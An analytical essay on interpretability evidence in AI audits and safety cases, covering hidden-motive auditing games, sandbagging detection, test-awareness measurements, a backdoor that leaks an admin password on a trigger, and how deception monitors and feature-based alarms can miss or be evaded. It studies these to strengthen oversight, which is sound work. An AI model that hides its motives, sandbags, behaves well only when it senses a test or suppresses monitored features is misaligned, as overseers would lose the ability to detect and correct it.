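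The agent hadn't been told the answer, but the researchers' knowledge of it still helped. They trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When a tool was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never reward models. The researchers had used that later position for their other Claude models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have known to choose the earlier layer instead.

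The agents' expectations also mattered. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, did better than agents that could search all the data. Those with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from there.

The target model in this exercise always had the hidden motive, so the results don't show how often an agent would report one in a model without it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models trained to hide their abilities. The auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart and at first flagged all three harmless ones.

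Planted motives may also be a poor guide to behaviour that arises by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours that nobody had planted. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

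They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a third tool for reading activations than it did by reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a motive, so the two results are compatible. But an auditor who wants to know why a model did something will often need this kind of causal information.

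### Did Claude know it was being tested?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it tests such as a simulated chance to blackmail an engineer. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model recognised that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test.

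On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they counted 16% of transcripts as test-aware, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% on real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

Rare errors can produce a large percentage when a transcript counts if just one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If one description in 290 did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 16% of transcripts would contain at least one. The low figure for real conversations shows that mistakes are much rarer than this on ordinary text. They could be more common on text that looks like a test, whether or not the model represents it as one.

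No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made three indirect checks:

- They compared tests with real use, and found more signs of awareness in most of the tests.
- They added to the activations a pattern computed from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. This increased the signs of awareness, and subtracting the pattern reduced them.
- They rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to sound more realistic. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

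The tool also missed cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model stated it outright.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these checks show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that they show it is a belief about being tested. A state that registers an artificial-sounding prompt, or the format of a standard test, would respond the same way. The experiment with the added pattern doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the tool can detect such a pattern when someone has added it.

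How much it matters whether a model believes it is being tested depends on the auditor's purpose. An auditor checking whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use has reason to worry even if the model lacks that belief, since it could behave better whenever a prompt seems artificial. But the auditor does need to know whether the model has the belief if the question is whether it is trying to fool its examiners.

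### True themes, invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often include false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable. The researchers advise users to read for themes and to confirm anything important by other means.

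The researchers did this themselves in several cases. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. Because of this, the researchers looked for faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

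More training may not reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate as growing under this kind of training in other models, and proposes a training method that limits the growth.

Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the scoring. A description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this idea on one publicly available autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above a description of some other activation in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the right description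 above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result could easily be chance. The altered claims were about the text, so a reader could check them, but auditors care most about claims about the model's intentions, which nobody can check by reading the text.

### Where do the investigator's interests go?

Natural language autoencoders remove one way that an auditor's expectations can shape the findings. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an auditor to the model's fixation on Russian if the descriptions hadn't mentioned it first. But someone still chooses the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, to use Méloux and colleagues' terms for an explanatory task. The investigator's interests still affect the audit through these choices, where they are harder to see.

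The verbaliser learned to write from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, so it may describe activations in terms of thoughts and plans whether or not those terms fit. It can also add knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found this in two earlier methods for turning activations into text. When the describing model had learned facts that the model under study had not, its descriptions often contained its own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, a model given only the original text, without any activations, did at least as well as the better of the two methods.

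Auditors' expectations don't seem to fully explain what they find with natural language autoencoders. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small Qwen model to guess people's native languages from essays they had written in English. The model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but couldn't report when asked directly.

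The measure of error also favours information that helps to reconstruct the activation, which may not be the information that matters for safety. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse even as the reconstructions continued to improve. One of these tests measured whether the descriptions revealed how the model had solved a maths problem. They could reduce false claims by rewarding true ones, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

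Finally, whoever reads the descriptions has to decide which themes among thousands of them deserve attention, and what counts as a reference to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the second decision was difficult because a description might mention a test or just a task in the format of one. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automated grader on 97%. This shows that the grader applied their definition consistently, but someone with another definition would have got a different percentage.

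### Searching for a named danger

Auditors can still legitimately search for a particular danger. A doctor who tests for tuberculosis chooses which disease to look for, but the result depends on the patient's lungs. The doctor would be at fault only if the test came back positive or negative for everyone. Šekrst and Geld similarly say that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

The controls an audit needs depend on its result. If an auditor reports a deception mechanism, we need to know that the same search would have found nothing in a model without one. Running the search on randomised networks is an easy test of this. Harmless models with odd habits are a harder and more realistic test, and Taylor and colleagues found that auditors can fail it badly. If the auditor reports no deception mechanism, we need to know that the search would have found one had it been there. Randomised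 networks can't show this, so the auditor has to try the search on models in which somebody has planted such a mechanism.

Anthropic's exercise gives an idea of how much a failed search is worth. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an agent that would find such a motive 15% of the time finds nothing. Even if the agent never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to

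(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 9%.

Ten failures would bring it down to about 2% if they were independent, but runs with the same tool on the same layer are not independent. If that layer contains no trace of the motive, all ten will fail to detect it.

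## What do safety cases ask of interpretability evidence?

Lowering the chance of a hidden motive from 10% to 9% is useful, but the decision to release the model also depends on how much harm a model with such a motive could do and how much risk people will accept. Developers can set out their reasoning in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

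A safety case has four parts. Buhl and colleagues illustrate them with a model that is too weak to do serious harm, and the last column shows where interpretability could come in:

| Part | Example from Buhl and colleagues | With interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million | The same |
| Argument | The model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried | The model has no mechanism for pursuing a hidden plan, or its developers would notice if it used one |
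| Evidence | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Searches of the model's activations, and trials of those searches on models with planted problems |
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and improvements beyond a set amount require a new case | Also the version of the model and the kinds of conversation that researchers studied |

A safety case has to be about outcomes, so a claim about a mechanism can't be its objective. The claim belongs in the argument that connects the experiments to the objective. If researchers spend several weeks looking inside the model and find nothing, someone still has to explain why that result makes a disaster less likely.

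The objective and scope also limit which phenomena the auditor can choose, since they determine which harms matter and in what setting. But somebody still has to turn "an event with at least 1,000 deaths" into something to look for inside a network, and two competent teams could do this differently.

We can use the example's objective to see how much a failed search contributes. Considering only models with hidden motives,

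yearly risk = P(hidden motive) × P(such an event in a year, given the motive).

If the chance of a motive is 10%, the second probability has to be below 1 in a million. If a search lowers the chance of a motive to 9%, the second probability can rise to about 1.1 in a million, so the rest of the safety case has to be nearly as strong as before.

### The argument from features of high concern

Suppose a model may be able to cause a catastrophe, and may also be able to do badly on purpose when someone tests it. Its developers can't argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, and they can't take its good behaviour at face value. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for such a model, the first of which relies mainly on interpretability. The sketches are hypothetical and don't represent company policy. In the first, the imagined developers proceed roughly as follows:

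1. They find features of high concern. They train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model and list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which showed no sign of dangerous ability in sabotage tests, helps them pick out features that match the list. They also instruct or steer the main model to misbehave and see which features become active. They then sort the features by hand. Deception is of moderate concern, while an intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
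2. They check that the features respond to dangerous plans. They build three deliberately misaligned models, chosen to represent the most plausible ways a model could go wrong. In all three, some of the features are active whenever the model acts against its developers, and these features stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents the harmful behaviour. A second team then tries to build a misaligned model that escapes the whole procedure, and fails.
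3. They watch the features while people use the model. If a feature of high concern becomes active, the session ends. Researchers study what happened if the user's agreement allows it.
4. They withdraw the model if such features become active more than a handful of times, and go back to a weaker one.

An auditor who searches a model once and finds nothing can report only that result. The imagined developers can say more because they have seen similar features respond in dangerous models, and they keep monitoring the model after release.

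They also need to rule out that the model behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test. They tell it either that it is in a test or that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring, and strengthen features related to truth so that it treats the statement as true. If its behaviour and test scores are much the same either way, they conclude that it isn't adjusting them to whether it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this check could fail if the model notices something odd about its activations.

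The developers claim only that highly concerning reasoning always triggers features of high concern, not that those features are real components of the model's reasoning. This is easier to defend than "we have found the mechanism for sabotage", and it doesn't require anyone to say where that mechanism ends. But Anthropic concedes that the method probably works only if a consistent set of features or circuits explains the model's reasoning well.

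### How do you find a feature that almost never activates?

The results in the sketch are hypothetical, and it is unclear whether developers could get them. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, whose 2025 paper made instruction-pair probes popular, asked how developers would complete even the first step. A feature of high concern must stay inactive in nearly all ordinary use, or developers would have to withdraw a harmless model. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training texts, and people label a feature by looking at examples that activate it. Developers therefore need examples that activate the feature, though such examples should be very rare in ordinary use.

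Developers could get such examples in several ways, none very satisfactory. They could learn the features from the model before safety training and hope that they still work afterwards. They could show the model records of harmful behaviour it did not produce. They could tell it to behave badly, but a model that will attempt a catastrophe on request is already too dangerous to release. Or they could alter its activations until it misbehaves, though a feature found this way might not mean the same thing in the unaltered model.

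Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could probably get enough evidence to think the features likely carry over to real use, but that high confidence would be difficult to reach. Later results support this worry. The lie detector trained mostly on instructed lies missed nearly all the lies that models told without instruction.

Features of moderate concern are easier to study because they are also active in harmless situations. For example, researchers could find a deception feature by having a model lie while playing a shady car salesman, then test whether the feature is also active when a model assures someone that sabotaged code is safe.

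According to the sketch, finding features of high concern is an open problem, and developers might need a rule about combinations, such as raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active but features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. Such a rule would help reduce false alarms, which are a serious difficulty for the fourth step. Anthropic expects a feature for harmful intent to be active when the model writes about Voldemort, for example. If a feature were falsely active in just one conversation in a million, and the model had ten million conversations a day, there would be about ten false alarms on the first day, which is already more than a handful.

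The second step also depends heavily on the three misaligned models being realistic. A model that went wrong in a fourth way might not activate any of the features. Repeating the contest with the second team would help, but Anthropic points out that the developers could end up with a procedure that mostly catches the kinds of model people know how to build. It is also unclear how to score the contest. If the developers miss one model, improve their procedure and catch all the later ones, they may have fixed the problem or merely adapted to their opponents.

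Finally, a model might learn to keep the features inactive. To avoid teaching it to do this, the imagined developers never use the features in training. They consider it implausible that the model could learn to suppress the features without such training, but Anthropic gives little support for that assumption. One reader proposed testing it by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible. If larger models were better at this, the assumption would look less plausible.

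### Reliable safeguard or extra layer?

The usual reason for basing a safety case on interpretability despite these difficulties is that a clever deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but faking the computations behind that output would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. Some people go further and claim it is the only such path, though Amodei doesn't explicitly claim this in the essay.

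Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on the difficulties of evaluating deception detectors, once held both views and argued against them in 2025. He agrees that tests of behaviour are unreliable, but thinks that people who reject them for this reason should apply the same standard to interpretability. Its tools miss features and explain only part of what a model does. Researchers have no independent record of what is happening inside a network, so they have trouble measuring their progress. To show that a model has no deception circuit, they might have to understand 99% of it, or 99.99%, and nobody knows which. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

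Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that either approach will achieve this for AI systems far more capable than people unless there is a major breakthrough. He is less sure what large numbers of AI systems might discover if they did the research.

He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one layer of evidence among several. A probe that needs little compute could screen every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Researchers could also use interpretability to investigate strange behaviour, then confirm their explanation by other means.

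An extra layer helps only to the extent that it catches cases the other layers miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of models with a hidden motive, and an interpretability audit misses 85%, the AI agent's best result in Anthropic's exercise. If the two fail independently, 17% of these models go undetected. If the audit catches only models that the tests also catch, the figure stays at 20%.

The evidence so far favours Nanda's position. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* caught 94% of one model's lies about its goal, which is impressive and more than enough for a useful layer of defence, but far below 99.9%. Amodei could reply that he was describing where the research might lead, and it has improved quickly. The features-of-high-concern argument needs interpretability to be almost as reliable as he hopes, because it includes almost no other way to catch a dangerous model. A developer with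 many other safeguards needs much less from interpretability.

### What developers have used so far

The first real attempt, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, looked quite different from the sketch. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report took about six months and information from hundreds of people. Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety hasn't reached.

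The company had expected to argue, largely independently, that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that people would notice and stop it if it tried. Bowman says the first argument was already becoming dubious, since current models could do quite scary things without monitoring. The second nearly worked, because he was fairly convinced that the models had no lasting malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that something in a conversation might occasionally make a model act out of character.

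Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own weights. It defended a few dozen small claims and then used them to argue that each pathway was unlikely. In his talk, Bowman mentions interpretability as possible support for the argument about intentions and as a way to strengthen future reports. He doesn't credit it with ruling out any of the nine pathways.

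Anthropic has since relied more on interpretability, which went from possible evidence to cited evidence in less than a year. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited its interpretability research as evidence about the model's goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report in March 2026. The system cards later that year included findings from features and from the tool that translates activations into English. Anthropic uses this evidence alongside monitoring and behavioural tests.

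Bowman was worried about failures that occur only in unusual conversations, and interpretability work has not closed that gap. Anthropic did not expect the interpretability work on Opus 4.6 to catch misalignment outside the contexts it covered. If behavioural tests and searches of activations use the same conversations, they will tend to miss the same failures.

### What outside assessors can check

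In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems as one aim. Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the evaluators still can't see the details of the models' architecture. METR may be able to check how Anthropic's researchers reached a conclusion about a circuit, but without those details it could be hard to repeat the analysis independently.

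OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors, three of which will examine questions that matter to almost any safety case. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

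The fourth firm, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools and will do most of the interpretability work. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

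Interpretability is useful for debugging, but using it this way can conflict with using the same tools as evidence for a safety case. If researchers keep changing the training until a worrying feature stops activating, the resulting model may no longer have bad intentions, or its bad intentions may no longer activate that feature. Because both outcomes are possible, the feature's inactivity is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's hypothetical developers avoid this problem by not using their features in training. OpenAI could do something similar by reserving some measurements for the final assessment.

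Critics mostly object to OpenAI's terms of access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls the description of Goodfire's role the vaguest of the four. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism seems fair, since "deep access" could mean many things.

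These conversations matter especially for interpretability. Mahale found that the circuit an analyst reports can depend heavily on the settings. An assessor who receives only the final result can't know how many other settings the company tried first, but the people who ran the analysis could tell them.

### What safety engineers object to

Engineers have used safety cases since the 1960s, and some of them think AI researchers have adopted the term without the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize research on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on release, when a model counts as safe because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, although companies also test how its engines cope with bird strikes.

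This is a good criticism of absence claims. An auditor who finds no dangerous goal in a finished model has not explained why the model would lack one. Interpretability might be more useful earlier, when developers can still act on what they find. For example, Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of activations to find the faulty training data that made Claude answer in Russian. Feakins and colleagues mention interpretability only briefly, saying that it could inform a safety case by providing a qualitative understanding of the model.

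They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. Developers could easily make the same mistake with interpretability by listing inactive features directly under the claim that a model has no dangerous goals.

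Safety engineers also make choices that depend on someone's interests, because they have to decide what counts as a hazard before they can assess a risk. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. Engineers still treat the resulting assessment as useful. They write down the hazards and what they did about each one, and a named person or organisation takes responsibility for the remaining risk. An auditor could do the same with the list of concepts used to search for dangerous features. Other people could then object if, for example, the list included deception but not flattery.

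The benefit of safety cases is uncertain even in older industries. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this, and that critics think they give a false sense of assurance.

### Does the person deciding understand the evidence?

Someone could also approve a good safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is becoming more likely, because companies decide under time pressure and AI systems can write documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them. They propose that the people who decide whether to train or deploy a model should have to demonstrate their understanding.

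Their method requires two documents. The first sets out what there is to understand and why that account is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the argument is coherent, based on evidence, and consistent with other sources, or explain why it differs from them. It also has to identify "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the purpose. In the second document, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They support this by showing that they can explain the case, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

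Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent that might secretly work against the company. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not run them on anyone, so it is not yet known whether they can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer.

The idea of a felicitous falsehood suits interpretability because a circuit leaves out most of the network and a feature's label is at best a rough summary. A decision-maker therefore has to ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. Anthropic's label for one feature, "unsafe and risky code", might be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read first. But a decision-maker who used the label to predict the effect of strengthening the feature would probably expect riskier behaviour, whereas the model actually searched for passwords less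 often. After making that mistake in a test, they would know not to approve a safeguard that works by adjusting the feature, at least until they could explain the result.

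## Which assumptions about real mechanisms does a safety case need?

Using a feature to choose transcripts and using it to adjust a model rest on different assumptions about the network. Suppose an auditor finds a direction in a model's activations that is strong when the model lies about its test results, and removing the direction stops the lies. The auditor, or someone who reads the audit, might then assume any of the following:

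- *Effect*: on the inputs the auditor tested, the direction is strong when the model lies, and removing it stops the lies.
- *Persistence*: the same holds when people use the model for real work.
- *Coverage*: every way in which the model could produce the harm involves this direction or something else that the auditor's method would detect.
- *Uniqueness*: there is only one correct way to divide the network into parts, and this direction is one of them.
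- *Recurrence*: other models lie by means of the same mechanism.

The later assumptions go further beyond what the auditor observed, but they don't build on one another. A method could cover every route to a harm even if people can correctly divide the network into mechanisms in several ways. A network could also have only one correct division, even if the auditor has examined only a small part of it.

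Craver's argument that mechanism boundaries depend on purposes directly threatens only the uniqueness assumption. It is also relevant to coverage, because someone has to specify which harm the routes lead to.

### Four uses of a finding

How much an auditor has to assume depends on what the finding is for:

| Use | Effect | Persistence | Coverage | Uniqueness | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
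| A warning that the model may be deceptive | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if the auditor measured false alarms on this model |
| A claim that the model has no mechanism for deception | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Usually needed, because detection rates come from test models |
| A fix applied to a component | Needed | Needed | Needed if the fix has to end the harm, not if it only has to reduce it | Not needed | Not needed |
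| An inference from a deliberately misaligned test model | Needed | Needed | Needed only for a claim of absence | Not needed | Needed, at least for whatever the detector responds to |

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

An example with invented numbers shows why coverage matters much more to an absence claim than to a warning. An auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and runs a search that either raises an alarm or stays silent. The search raises an alarm 1% of the time if the model is honest, 95% of the time if it deceives in a way the search covers, and 2% of the time if it deceives in some other way.

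Let *c* be the chance that the model's deception, if there is any, is of the covered kind. The overall detection rate is

d = 0.95c + 0.02(1 − c),

and Bayes' rule gives

P(deceptive, given silence) = 0.10(1 − d) / [0.10(1 − d) + 0.90 × 0.99],

P(deceptive, given an alarm) = 0.10d / [0.10d + 0.90 × 0.01].

If the covered kind is certain to be the relevant one, silence lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.6%. If the covered kind is only 20% likely to be the relevant one, silence lowers it to about 8.2%, while an alarm still raises it to about 70%:

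| Chance that the covered kind is the relevant one | Chance of deception after silence | Chance of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 84% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 70% |
| 0% | 9.9% | 18% |

If the search detects 20% of deceptive models, it misses most of them, but a deceptive model is still about 20 times as likely as an honest one to set off the alarm. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is honest, because most deceptive models wouldn't set it off either.

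A better detector for the covered kind of deception would hardly help. Even if it caught every such case, a search that found nothing would still leave an 8.1% chance of deception. To bring that chance below 1% with the original detector, the auditor would have to be about 96% sure that the covered kind is the relevant one. Tests on known kinds of lie can't justify that confidence, so the auditor would need something else, such as an understanding of what the model's training rewarded.

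The false-alarm rate matters more when the alarm goes off than when it doesn't. If honest models set off the alarm 10% of the time in real use, an alarm in the 20% case would raise the chance of deception to only 19%, while no alarm would leave it at 8.9%.

Examples of lies that a search misses are easy to find. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined a published set of features for Google's Gemma models while a model lied in a game. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples, so an auditor watching the features with the most obvious names would usually have seen no sign of the lie. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

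*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives a hypothetical example of the same mistake. An auditor examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that the model has no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. The survey recommends that auditors report exactly where they looked, for instance among the 10% of connections that seemed most important.

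Coverage depends on which routes to deception an auditor has checked, not on how much of the network they have examined. If a model always wrote out its deceptive plans, an auditor could cover every route by reading them. Without that guarantee, an auditor could miss the only route that matters even after examining 99% of the network.

Researchers also often search a simplified copy of the network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues point out that such a copy can produce the same output by a different computation. The absence of a deception circuit in the copy is therefore only weak evidence that the original has none.

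### Fixing a component

A safety case must assume more about a model's mechanisms when it relies on a fix than when it relies on a warning, which can work from a correlation alone. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the model mistakes one case for another. A probe can detect lies if only the first condition holds, but removing a direction from the activations will stop the lies only if the model uses that information.

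An intervention can also produce the expected change for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's activations along a direction that seemed to carry a known feature. The behaviour changed as expected, but it changed in the same way when they used a direction at right angles to the first. The experiment therefore didn't show that the behaviour normally depends on the first direction.

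A developer might not mind, since the behaviour did change, but it becomes a problem if they rely on the explanation to predict what the fix will do elsewhere. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten well-known papers. They report the same result for 30 more, but this evidence is weaker because the people who classified those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details.

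One of Barez and colleagues' examples shows how narrow a successful fix can be. A web service uses a model with a backdoor. When a prompt contains a secret trigger followed by "The default admin password is", the model gives the password. The developer fixes it like this:

1. Add noise to the prompt's representation, so that the model no longer produces the password.
2. Restore the original activations of one block of neurons at a time, and see which block does most to bring the password back.
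3. Change that block's weights so that the model ends its reply instead of giving the password.

The model then passes the test on that prompt, but the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker put the trigger in front of a differently worded question or asked in Spanish. A fix that prevented 90 out of 100 password leaks a year would be well worth making. But if a single leak would be a disaster, the developer would also have to cover the other routes to a leak.

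Some fixes also fail unnoticed. Researchers can reduce a behaviour by adding a pattern to the model's activations, but Barez and colleagues note that such patterns often work less well on related tasks, and nothing raises an error when one stops working. They advise developers to keep measuring the effect during deployment and to have a cautious default ready in case it fades.

### Learning from models built to misbehave

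Nobody has a large collection of models that became deceptive on their own, so an auditor who reports a detection rate of 95% probably measured it on models deliberately trained to deceive, which researchers call model organisms. An auditor who applies the same rate to a commercial model assumes that the mechanisms behind deception in the model organisms recur there in some form.

We have some reason to expect mechanisms to recur across models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite the representations that different models share as one sign that a general theory is emerging. But the theory they foresee makes predictions about average cases, while a safety case must cover the worst ones. They also expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and model organisms are handcrafted and often small.

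Researchers usually make a model organism by taking a finished model and training it further on examples of one odd behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent could often work out what a model had been trained to do by comparing its activations with those of the original model, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong and that ordinary training on varied data would leave weaker ones.

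Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability tools.

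The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a quirk might arise in practice. They were usually much harder to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's replies.

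These models all learned the same few quirks, so detection rates can differ widely even when the behaviour recurs. In the numerical example, suppose the covered kind is certainly the relevant one, but the true detection rate is 50% instead of the 95% measured on test models. If the audit detected nothing, the chance of deception would then be 5.3%, about nine times the 0.6% that the auditor would report.

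If most test models are unusually easy to read, they are more useful for rejecting a tool than for approving one. A tool that can't find a planted quirk will probably struggle with one that arose by itself, but a tool that finds it may only be detecting traces of the extra training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking test models for this problem by measuring how natural their activations are. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and quirks much simpler than deception, so their results don't show how serious the problem is in the models that companies audit.

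A safety case doesn't always need the same mechanism to recur across models. Two models could produce lies through different mechanisms that both leave a signal the same probe can detect. But a developer who wants to copy a fix from one model to another must assume that the component they remove does the same job in both.

### Does a network have one correct explanation?

None of the four uses needs uniqueness, though some researchers believe in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, made up of computations over the representations it has learned. A researcher's account is faithful to the ur-explanation to the extent that the activations it predicts match the network's own at every layer. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness score for the name task, which compares only outputs.

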